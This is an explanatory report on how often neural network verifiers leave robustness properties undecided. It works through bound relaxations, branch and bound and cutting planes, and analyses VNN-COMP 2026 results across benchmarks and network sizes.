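# How the share of undecided cases changes as verified neural networks grow

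## Verdicts, unknown rates and certified accuracy

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in some region. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear step, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It is easy to compute the output for one input, but much harder to establish what the network does over a whole region. Testing cannot establish this because the region contains too many inputs to run.

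Programs that attempt such proofs are called verifiers. A verifier may find a proof, find an input that breaks the property, or stop with neither. It matters how often verifiers stop with neither, and whether that share rises as networks grow, to anyone who hopes to offer guarantees about the networks people actually use. Measuring the share takes care because much of the literature reports accuracies instead.

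### The question put to a verifier

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the question as an implication. For a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the verifier has to show that

x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y.

The standard example is local robustness. A network correctly labels a photograph "dog", and an adversary can change each pixel value by up to ε, the perturbation radius. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, then ε = 2/255 allows two steps up or down. X is the box of all images within that distance of the original, and Y is the set of outputs in which "dog" scores higher than every other class. The margin is the "dog" score minus the highest rival score. The network is robust at this photograph exactly when m*, the smallest margin in X, is above zero.

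*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a property that does not concern images. It comes from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that recommend turns to keep aircraft from colliding. For every input with an intruder straight ahead on a head-on course, the network must not rate a strong left or a strong right turn as the worst option.

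### Verified, falsified, unknown

An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. It counts as verified when the tool has proved the property for every allowed input, and as falsified when the tool has found a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lands outside Y. Competition tables label verified instances UNSAT and falsified ones SAT because the file given to the tool describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that none exists. All other instances count as unknown, whether the tool prints "unknown", runs out of time or crashes.

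A single point that violates the property is enough to falsify it. Tools usually search for one with an adversarial attack, most often projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts somewhere in the box and repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the network's error. If the attack succeeds, anyone can check the result by running the network once on that point. A failed attack doesn't prove that the property holds, because the search may have missed a violating point.

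Computing m* exactly is NP-hard, which means that every known method can become impractically slow as the problem grows. To prove robustness, verifiers instead compute a lower bound, a number guaranteed to be no greater than m*. They get it by relaxation, replacing the network's true outputs with a simpler set that contains them. If the lower bound is above zero, so is m*, and the instance is verified. If the bound is negative, m* could still be positive or negative, as Wang, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Beta-CROWN*. For example, a bound of −0.3 is consistent with a true minimum of 0.2, in which case the network is robust and the relaxation was too loose, but also with a true minimum of −0.1, in which case the network is not robust.

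A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, so it cannot report "verified" when its bound is −0.3 and it has found no counterexample. Whether it can report "falsified" depends on the definition. Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, a sound but incomplete solver may return "violated" whenever its over-approximated outputs extend outside Y, even if the property holds. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) likewise describes relaxed verifiers as conservatively flagging safe networks as unsafe. This report uses a stricter convention, in which "falsified" requires an actual counterexample and a negative bound without one counts as unknown.

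Soundness is also a mathematical claim, but verifiers run on computers that round numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that an attacker could exploit rounding error in some verifiers, and concluded that no complete verifier using floating-point arithmetic at the time offered a real guarantee. Some developers have since addressed this, including those of PyRAT, a French tool, who claim floating-point soundness when it runs on ordinary processors. Most published results still count cases as "verified" without ruling out errors from rounding or software bugs.

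Much of the public record of these verdicts comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. In the first year each team used its own hardware, with 4 to 40 processors, so the results were not comparable. Since 2021 the organisers have run every tool themselves on Amazon cloud machines of roughly equal cost. Tools read the network in one standard file format (ONNX) and the property in another (VNN-LIB). *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony, Gimelli and colleagues, 2026) now supplies the formal syntax that the first version lacked. Participants and industrial users propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances, each with its own time limit. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks, as described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen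 and colleagues, 2026). Tools earned 10 points for a correct verdict, earned nothing for a timeout, crash or "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong result.

With those stakes, a guess is worth making only if it is right more than fifteen times out of sixteen. Tools still give wrong results. In the 2026 regular track, the organisers' counts ranged from 1 for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for a newcomer called Agate. Agate's author attributes some of its wrong results to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

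### When more time helps

Whether more computing time could resolve an "unknown" depends on the kind of verifier that returned it. An incomplete verifier computes its bounds, possibly refines them a little, and stops, so more time would not change its answer. A complete verifier would decide every instance given unlimited time and memory, so when it returns "unknown", it is usually because someone stopped it before it finished. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows how to build a complete verifier from an incomplete one using branch and bound, which splits the input region into smaller pieces, runs a quick incomplete verifier on each, and splits again wherever the bound is still too loose.

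Better relaxations do not remove the difference. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that for some ReLU networks, even the most precise layer-by-layer convex relaxation, which considers all the neurons in a layer jointly, cannot give exact bounds and can have arbitrarily large error. Verifiers get past this limit by splitting the problem into subproblems.

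SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline entered in VNN-COMP 2026, runs a PGD attack, tries two rounds of incomplete bounds, and then stops. On the 186 ACAS Xu instances, it verified 54, falsified 38 and left 94 undecided. Three tools that go on to split the undecided cases decided all 186, each within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, so the 94 unknowns were due to SuperSimple's method and not to any feature of the networks that made them unavoidable.

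The time limit given to a complete verifier matters, though often less than one might expect. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared ways of training image classifiers to make proofs about them easier. They ran α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, then examined what a limit of 100 seconds would have produced. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the set of best available trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy was the same. The total verification time for one training method at ε = 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208. The other 1,100 or so hours had gone to images that had already used up 100 seconds, and although some verdicts may have changed in that time, the comparison did not. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder data set with 200 classes, the limit had to be 250 seconds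 for the comparison to hold.

### The unknown rate

For N instances, the unknown rate is

U = 1 − (verified + falsified) / N.

The competition tables report the decided fraction, 1 − U, in a column headed "Solved". On the 2026 benchmark built from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), α,β-CROWN verified 127 of 200 instances and falsified 33, so it decided 80% and its U was 20%. With the same networks, images and time limits, SuperSimple falsified 33 instances and verified none, so its U was 83.5%. An unknown rate therefore depends on the tool and the time limit as well as the network, and quoting one for a network alone makes little sense. It also depends on how the instances were chosen. The proposers of this benchmark had removed images that a simple bounding method could already verify.

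### Reading undecided cases out of accuracy figures

Papers on robust training seldom report U. They usually report standard accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at radius ε. Many also report accuracy under attack, the share still classified correctly under the strongest perturbations an attack finds.

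These figures fit together. An image the network already gets wrong needs no further work, since the unperturbed picture is itself a counterexample. Every correctly classified image ends up verified, falsified or undecided. Taking all shares over the same set of test images,

standard accuracy = certified share + falsified share + undecided share.

Accuracy under attack is standard accuracy minus the falsified share, so it equals the certified share plus the undecided share. The undecided share is therefore the difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. True robust accuracy, which nobody can observe directly, lies between the two. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) likewise states that attack results can overestimate robustness and certified accuracy can underestimate it.

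Suppose we test three networks on 100 images each, and each network classifies 90 correctly. A verifier then checks each network's 90 correctly classified images.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Falsified | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| Undecided | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Certified accuracy | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Accuracy under attack | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| Unknown rate over the 90 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 27.8% |

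Anyone who looked only at certified accuracy would conclude that B and C are equally bad next to A. B really is more fragile: the verifier found counterexamples for 15 more images, and at most 55 of the 100 can be robust. C may be exactly as robust as A, or even more so. All that has changed is that the verifier failed on 15 images it could previously prove, and a better tool or a longer run might win some of them back. (The denominator needs watching too. With all 100 images posed as instances and the ten misclassified ones counted as falsified, A's unknown rate is 10%, which equals its undecided share.)

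Both patterns appear in real data. Ladner and colleagues report standard accuracy, certified accuracy and timeouts for pairs of convolutional networks, one of ordinary width and one wider, on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The falsified shares below are calculated by subtraction, assuming that every correctly classified image that was neither certified nor timed out had a counterexample. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had a standard accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% undecided and 10.92% falsified. The wider network had a slightly higher standard accuracy, 85.37%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%. Its falsified share was almost the same, at 10.76%, so the whole fall in certified accuracy came from the undecided share, which more than doubled to 14.33%.

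At ε = 8/255, certified accuracy also fell as the networks got wider, from 35.49% to 34.60%, but the undecided share barely changed (1.34% and 1.32%) while the falsified share rose from 20.36% to 21.82%. This smaller drop therefore reflects lower robustness, whereas the larger drop at 2/255 reflects a decline in what the verifier could prove.

The subtraction works only if both accuracies are measured on the same images at the same radius, which is not always true of published results. The gap also depends on the verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) found that networks trained with one relaxation in mind can look less robust when evaluated with a different one, which inflates the gap even though the network has not changed.

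Weak attacks also inflate the gap. If a verifier finds counterexamples that the published attack missed, accuracy under attack is too high, and the gap contains falsified images as well as undecided ones. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) repaired several known failures of PGD on networks trained for provable robustness. The repairs shifted accuracy under attack by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points. In one case they brought it to within 0.46 points of the proven lower bound, so most of the images that had looked undecided were in fact vulnerable. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, avoided the problem by using a single verifier for both counterexamples and proofs and reporting the undecided remainder. They also found that PGD missed a larger fraction of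 test images at larger ε. A gap taken from published accuracies is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the undecided share, and probably a looser one as the radius grows.

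## Why a sound verifier leaves cases undecided

Most modern verifiers run an adversarial attack on the network, compute a quick bound, tighten that bound, and then spend the remaining time splitting the problem into cases. Any stage can settle the instance. If none does before time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown".

A function small enough to check by hand shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a single input x between −1 and 1 and a network with two neurons:

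f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x).

The property is f(x) ≤ 0.6 for every allowed x, and it holds. The function is 0 up to x = −0.5, rises to 0.5 at x = 0 and stays there, so its maximum is 0.1 below the limit. You can see this on a graph when there is only one input, but you can't graph a function of thousands of inputs this way, so a verifier has to work from bounds.

### The attack

The attack comes first because it takes little compute and a single counterexample ends the verification. On f, a gradient attack that starts at x = −0.3 climbs to 0.5 and stops. If it starts below −0.5, where the function is flat, it doesn't move. Neither attack finds a value above 0.6, because none exists.

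Attacks can also miss counterexamples that exist. SoundnessBench, one of the 2026 competition benchmarks, contains instances with counterexamples that its designers hid from PGD attacks. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, the baseline that only runs attacks and computes bounds, found none of these counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Relaxing a neuron

Interval arithmetic gives the crudest bound by passing a lowest and a highest value through each operation. For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron's input x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so its output lies between 0 and 1.5. The second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The largest difference these bounds allow is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, far above 0.6, so the property remains undecided. To reach 1.5, x would have to be 1 in the first neuron and at most 0 in the second. The bounds include this impossible case because they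 are computed separately for each neuron, without the constraint that both receive the same x.

Linear relaxations do keep that record. Suppose bounds show that a neuron's input z lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the neuron simply outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. Such a neuron is stable and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable: its graph has a bend inside the range, and the relaxation replaces the bent line with a triangle:

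- ReLU(z) ≥ 0
- ReLU(z) ≥ z
- ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last constraint is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). It lies furthest above the true ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). For the range [−1, 1] the gap is 0.5, and for [−10, 10] it is 5. Loose bounds on a neuron's input therefore make its relaxation looser, which loosens the bounds on the next layer.

In the example, the first neuron has l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so ReLU(x + 0.5) ≤ 1.5(x + 1)/2 = 0.75(x + 1). The network subtracts the second neuron, so what matters there is the lower side of the triangle, max(0, x). Together they give

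f(x) ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − max(0, x).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.75 at x = 0, which is half the interval bound but still above 0.6. The true value at x = 0 is 0.5, and the extra 0.25 comes entirely from the triangle around the first neuron.

### Optimised bounds

Finding the best bound that the triangles allow means solving a linear program, which takes too long on large networks. Bound propagation is cheaper because it uses just one straight line below each unstable neuron, ReLU(z) ≥ αz. Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, but some slopes give much better bounds than others. In the example,

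f(x) ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − αx = 0.75 + (0.75 − α)x,

and the largest value of this on [−1, 1] is 0.75 + |0.75 − α|. A slope of 0 gives 1.5, no better than intervals. A slope of 1 gives 1.0, and a slope of 0.75 gives 0.75.

CROWN, the standard method of this kind, picks the slopes by a fixed rule. Its successor α-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step search that trains networks. Every slope is sound, so the bound is valid whenever the search stops. Here the search can lower the bound only to 0.75, the limit of the triangle relaxation. SuperSimple stops at this stage, so it would return "unknown" even though the property is true.

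### Branch and bound

A verifier that splits then considers two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. When x ≥ 0, both neurons are stable and f(x) = (x + 0.5) − x = 0.5. When x ≤ 0, the second neuron outputs 0. The first is still unstable, but its input now lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so its upper line is 0.5(x + 1), which never exceeds 0.5. The output is therefore below 0.6 in both cases, and together they cover every allowed x, so the verifier has proved the property.

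The quality of the bounds still matters after splitting. With interval arithmetic alone, a piece of width w on the right-hand side gives an upper bound of 0.5 + w, so the pieces could be no wider than 0.1. That side would then need ten pieces instead of the one that was enough with the linear bound.

In this example the second neuron's input is x itself, so the split separates the neuron's two states and also divides the input region. In networks larger than this one, a tool has to split either the input region or individual neurons. PyRAT splits the input region on small problems and individual ReLUs on larger networks.

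A network with k unstable neurons, each with two possible states, has up to 2^k combinations of states. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that once the search has fixed every neuron's state, the network is a single linear formula and easy to check. But no computer could go through all the combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and 2^300 is about 10^90. Yet three tools decided every ACAS Xu instance within two minutes.

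They can do this because the search rarely has to go far down the tree. Stable neurons never need splitting, and a branch closes as soon as its bound clears the threshold, even if some of its neurons are still unstable, as the first neuron was in the left-hand case above. Each split also narrows the ranges of other neurons and makes some of them stable, which happened to the first neuron on the right-hand side. Some combinations cannot occur; for example, x cannot be positive while x + 0.5 is negative. Developers have long relied on this. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early solver and tested it on ACAS Xu, reported that many cases required no splitting.

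Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, counted the subproblems that β-CROWN, the branching algorithm inside α,β-CROWN, visited on hard instances it went on to prove. The average was about 63,800 on one small CIFAR-10 network, 1,900 on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and 900 on Tiny ImageNet. For comparison, sixteen unstable neurons allow 65,536 combinations of active and inactive states. The averages cover only instances that β-CROWN proved, so they leave out any that would have needed millions of subproblems. Each subproblem also takes longer on a larger network, so fewer fit within the time limit, and the lower counts on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet therefore don't show that those instances are easier.

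The number of subproblems also depends on which neuron the verifier splits first. A good choice tightens the bound in both subproblems, while a poor one leaves both almost as hard as the original. Verifiers choose by rules of thumb, and *Learning to Split* proposes using reinforcement learning to guide the choice.

### When the time runs out

A proof by cases is complete only when every case is closed. If a verifier has closed 60,000 subproblems and one is still open when time runs out, the verdict is "unknown", just as if it had closed none. The open subproblem might contain a counterexample or need only one more split to close.

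This may also help explain why extra time often helps so little. In the worst case, each additional level of splitting doubles the number of subproblems, so ten times as much time allows only three more levels. The CIFAR-10 comparison by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos is consistent with this, since its results were the same with a tenfold longer time limit. The remaining instances may still be solvable, because a tighter bound might close their branches much earlier.

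### Cutting planes

A verifier can tighten its bound by adding cutting planes, or cuts. A cut is an extra linear constraint that shrinks the relaxed set without removing any possible counterexample, so the verifier remains sound.

A relaxation can be written by giving each unstable neuron a switch s that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. The switch is always 0 or 1 in the real network, but the relaxation also allows fractions between them, which cause much of its looseness.

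GCP-CROWN, another algorithm inside α,β-CROWN, obtains cuts from a general-purpose solver for mixed integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. It applies the cuts during bound propagation on a graphics processor. This works well on small networks. But on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks, Zhou and colleagues found that the solver could not finish its first linear relaxation within 200 seconds, so GCP-CROWN had no cuts to apply and did no better than β-CROWN.

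Zhou and colleagues propose a method called BICCOS, which takes its cuts from the branch-and-bound search. Suppose the search has proved the property for the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so

s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1.

This constraint rules out a relaxed solution such as s₁ = s₃ = 0.4. In general, if a closed subproblem had fixed the neurons in a set P as active and those in a set N as inactive, the cut is

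Σ(i in P) sᵢ − Σ(i in N) sᵢ ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P.

These cuts achieve little as they stand. If the search first split on neuron 1, that neuron is active everywhere on the other side of the tree, so s₁ = 1 there and the constraint already holds. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut by dropping the fixed neurons that contributed least to the bound and recomputing the bound. If the property still holds for the enlarged case, the shorter cut excludes more. Before the main search, BICCOS also builds several shallow trees with different splits, because a cut from any of them is valid in all the others.

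The developers ran all three methods on the same machine. The table gives the percentage of instances each method proved. The last column gives the percentage with no known counterexample, which is the most any sound method could prove.

| | β-CROWN, no cuts | GCP-CROWN, solver cuts | BICCOS | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
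| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

BICCOS reduced the undecided share from 5.5% to 1.0% on the MNIST network, which classifies handwritten digits, and from 24.5% to 21.5% on CIFAR-100. It therefore resolved about four fifths of the remaining cases on MNIST and an eighth on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with undecided cases being harder to resolve in larger networks, but the comparison is not controlled, because the networks also differ in training and data, and the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out easy images.

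BICCOS's smaller searches are consistent with its higher proof rates. On the small CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN visited about 63,800 subproblems on average and BICCOS visited 9,900. Zhou and colleagues also passed their cuts to an ordinary solver that ran without a graphics processor. It was faster than a rival tool, Venus2, on all four benchmarks they tried, so the cuts themselves seem to help regardless of hardware. However, building the preliminary trees took 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening the cuts took 3 to 20 seconds on hard instances, so finding cuts may not be worthwhile when the time limit is short.

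On another CIFAR-10 network, CNN-A-Mix-4, the average search grew from about 1,600 subproblems to 10,100. BICCOS also proved more instances on this network (56% compared with 51%), and the newly proved ones probably needed longer searches, which would raise the average.

### The same function with more unstable neurons

If unstable neurons make proofs hard, the difficulty should depend on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. This can be tested with ReluSplitter, a tool that Li and Nguyen (2025) present in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*. It rewrites the network in an existing verification instance to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, so the property holds for the new network exactly when it holds for the original.

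A simple identity shows how a rewriting of this sort is possible. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable and outputs z. But for every z,

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

The two new neurons have inputs between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. At z = 2 the expression still equals 2, but relaxing the two ReLUs to triangles allows any value from 1.5 to 2.5. The new neurons leave the function unchanged but add slack that the verifier has to remove.

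Li and Nguyen report that the rewritten instances were significantly harder for state-of-the-art verifiers, so at least part of the difficulty depends on the encoding. This matters when relating unknown rates to network size, because two networks that behave identically can have different numbers of unstable neurons and different unknown rates.

The 2026 competition included a ReluSplitter benchmark of 120 instances, based on ACAS Xu and three sets of image-classification instances, with both original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120. NeuralSAT, which borrows techniques from solvers for logical formulas, decided 90%, and PyRAT decided 78.3%. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University created it over two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and it came second overall in the competition.

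| | Verified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 | 26 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 | 68 |

All five tools found the same number of counterexamples and differed only in how much they could prove. We would expect this if the encoding mainly affects bounds, because an attack uses the network's outputs and gradients, and rewriting the network preserves the outputs, and the gradients almost everywhere.

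The perfect scores show that the best tools can cope with the extra unstable neurons on networks of this size, which have at most 625,000 parameters. They don't show how much harder the rewriting made verification, because the published totals combine original and rewritten networks, and the tools had three times as long on the rewritten ones. We therefore can't tell from the totals how many of PyRAT's 26 undecided instances were due to the rewriting. Developers also had time to prepare, since *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a ReluSplitter benchmark built from the same four sources.

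Another limitation of ReluSplitter is that when the correct answer for the original property is unknown, it remains unknown for the rewritten one. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* avoids this by constructing instances whose correct answer can be proved mathematically. If a verifier returns "unknown" on a network that is robust by construction, the cause must be the verifier or its time limit. The paper also identifies numerical tolerance problems and a programming bug in popular verifiers.

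### How much branching adds

SuperSimple's results give a rough estimate of how many instances a verifier can decide without branching. In the 2026 regular track, it decided 1,551 of 3,373 instances, leaving 54.0% unknown. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164, leaving 6.2% unknown.

SuperSimple falls behind α,β-CROWN mainly in proofs. It found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182 (85% as many), but only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982 (27%). A simple attack is therefore fairly effective at finding violations, but proving that none exist usually takes more than a single pass of computing bounds, even when those bounds are optimised.

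Branching does not explain the whole difference. α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with a graphics processor, and SuperSimple ran on one without. α,β-CROWN also has cuts, and it can call a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers, all on a benchmark of encoded logic puzzles, so errors account for some of its shortfall on that benchmark.

SuperSimple also has no results on eight of the 24 benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN decided 470 instances. A lack of branching is probably not the cause on at least one of these, a benchmark of networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, where seven other tools decided all 62 instances. On the other 16 benchmarks, SuperSimple decided 55% of the instances and α,β-CROWN decided 96%.

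Even that comparison depends heavily on one benchmark. safeNLP, which tests small sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer, supplied 823 of SuperSimple's 1,551 decisions. Excluding safeNLP as well changes the figures to 42% and 93%. The selection of instances has the opposite effect on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the vision transformer benchmark (ViT). Their proposers removed images that CROWN-type bounds could already verify, so a baseline built on those bounds was certain to do badly there.

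Individual benchmarks give a better idea of when branching matters:

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware detection) | 150 | 120 | 121 |
| CORA (image classification) | 180 | 21 | 25 |
| Distribution shift (sheared digits) | 72 | 53 | 64 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 14 | 59 |

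On MalBeWare, the simple bounds proved all but one of the instances that α,β-CROWN proved. Kaulen wrote SuperSimple partly to expose benchmarks like this one, which are too easy to separate good verifiers from mediocre ones. α,β-CROWN also added little on CORA, but for a different reason, as it left 28 instances undecided under time limits that averaged only 30 seconds. On LinearizeNN, which has only four inputs, α,β-CROWN proved four times as many instances as SuperSimple. To isolate the contribution of branching, someone would have to run α,β-CROWN with and without it, keeping the machine, attack and bounds the same.

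## Unknown rates across networks in VNN-COMP 2026

α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, or 93.8%. Of the 209 it failed on, 208 were unknowns and one was a wrong answer. If size were the main obstacle, most of the 209 would involve the largest networks. The table below combines parameter counts from Ladner and colleagues with their results for α,β-CROWN on twelve benchmarks, starting with the largest networks. A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts, and the input dimension is roughly how many numbers go into the network.

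| Benchmark | Parameters | Input dimension | Instances | Unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138M | 150,000 | 18 | 0% |
| cGAN (image generation) | 500k–68M | 5 | 21 | 4.8% |
| TLLVerifyBench (synthetic functions) | 17k–67M | 2 | 32 | 0% |
| NN4Sys (databases, video streaming) | 33k–37M | 1–308 | 194 | 0% |
| MetaRoom (indoor camera images) | 466k–7.4M | 5,376 | 100 | 1.0% |
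| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5M–3.8M | 3,072 | 200 | 20.0% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6M | 9,408 | 200 | 11.5% |
| Traffic signs | 905k–1.7M | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 20.0% |
| CORA (digits, small photographs) | 575k–1.1M | 784–3,072 | 180 | 15.6% |
| ViT (small photographs) | 68k–76k | 3,072 | 200 | 38.5% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13k | 5 | 186 | 0% |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4k | 30 | 1,080 | 0% |

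Networks with more parameters did not always have higher unknown rates. VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two ViT networks, yet α,β-CROWN decided all the VGGNet16 instances and left more than a third of the ViT instances undecided. The two benchmarks also differ in their properties, some of which let only one pixel change for VGGNet16, and in their architectures. Vision transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. A larger input dimension did not always mean a higher unknown rate either, as TinyImageNet has three times the input dimension of CIFAR-100 but a lower unknown rate.

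Parameter counts can also exaggerate a network's complexity. The largest TLLVerifyBench networks have 67 million parameters, but many are zeros because the proposer had to stack several parallel computations into ordinary layers so that more tools could read the networks.

Size more clearly affects which tools can handle a network at all. Developers entered nine of the thirteen tools for VGGNet16, and five of the nine decided none of its 18 instances. The other four decided between 15 and 18. A table of the winner's results doesn't show this difference, because the winner is by definition the best-performing tool. Over the whole regular track, second-placed Vibecheck left 7.9% of instances undecided, PyRAT 20.6% and NeuralSAT 19.0%. NeuralSAT gave wrong answers on another 2.8%.

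α,β-CROWN's failures are concentrated in a few places. ViT accounts for 77 of them, CIFAR-100 for 40, CORA for 28, TinyImageNet for 23 and a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training for 22. These five, all made up of image classifiers, contain a quarter of the instances and 190 of the 209 failures. On the remaining 2,533 instances α,β-CROWN failed 19 times, or 0.75%.

The overall 6.2% therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks. safeNLP supplies almost a third of the instances, all of which involve very small networks and were decided. Without it, the failure rate would be 9.1%. If each of the 24 benchmarks had equal weight, the rate would be 6.6%, because several other benchmarks that α,β-CROWN decided completely have few instances and would count for more.

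### Proofs and counterexamples

An instance counts as decided whether a verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample, so a low unknown rate does not necessarily mean that verifiers can prove properties of a network. On Smart Turn, a benchmark in the competition's extended track, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 50 instances by finding counterexamples. The unknown rate is therefore 0%, although no property was proved. The same is true of a 50-instance benchmark that tests whether ACAS Xu networks respond monotonically to their inputs. α,β-CROWN decided all 245 instances in the extended track, but 154 of those decisions were counterexamples.

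Counterexamples usually take much less time to find than proofs. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN typically found a counterexample in little more than a second, while many of its proofs took between 20 and 60 seconds. A benchmark full of fragile networks can therefore have a low unknown rate even if the verifier is poor at proving robustness.

One way to correct for this is to leave out the falsified instances and ask what share of the rest stayed open:

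undecided / (verified + undecided).

This keeps easy counterexamples from lowering the rate. The rate is still not a pure measure of failed proofs, because some undecided instances may have counterexamples that nobody has found.

| Benchmark | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | Unknown rate | Undecided share without falsified instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 123 | 0 | 77 | 38.5% | 38.5% |
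| Challenging Certified Training | 27 | 11 | 22 | 36.7% | 44.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 36 | 9 | 20.0% | 100% |
| CORA | 25 | 127 | 28 | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 139 | 38 | 23 | 11.5% | 14.2% |

CORA looks moderately easy by its unknown rate, but harder than ViT by the share of unfalsified instances that were proved. α,β-CROWN falsified 127 of CORA's 180 instances and proved fewer than half of the remaining 53. No tool in the competition proved any property of the traffic sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN decided 80% of those instances, all by finding counterexamples. Over the whole regular track, it proved 1,982 of the 2,191 instances that it didn't falsify, or 90.5%.

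### How the instances were chosen

These rates don't estimate how often verification fails in practice, because the instances aren't a fair sample of the questions people want answered. Each benchmark's proposers choose its networks, properties and time limits, and the benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participating teams vote for it.

The rules cap the sum of a benchmark's time limits at six hours, though two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this, at 11.5 and 15 hours. A proposer can divide the six hours among many instances with short limits or a few with long ones. The average limit per instance was 20 seconds for safeNLP, 100 seconds for ViT and CIFAR-100, and 1,200 seconds for VGGNet16. VGGNet16, the largest network in the table, therefore had twelve times as long per instance as the ViT networks.

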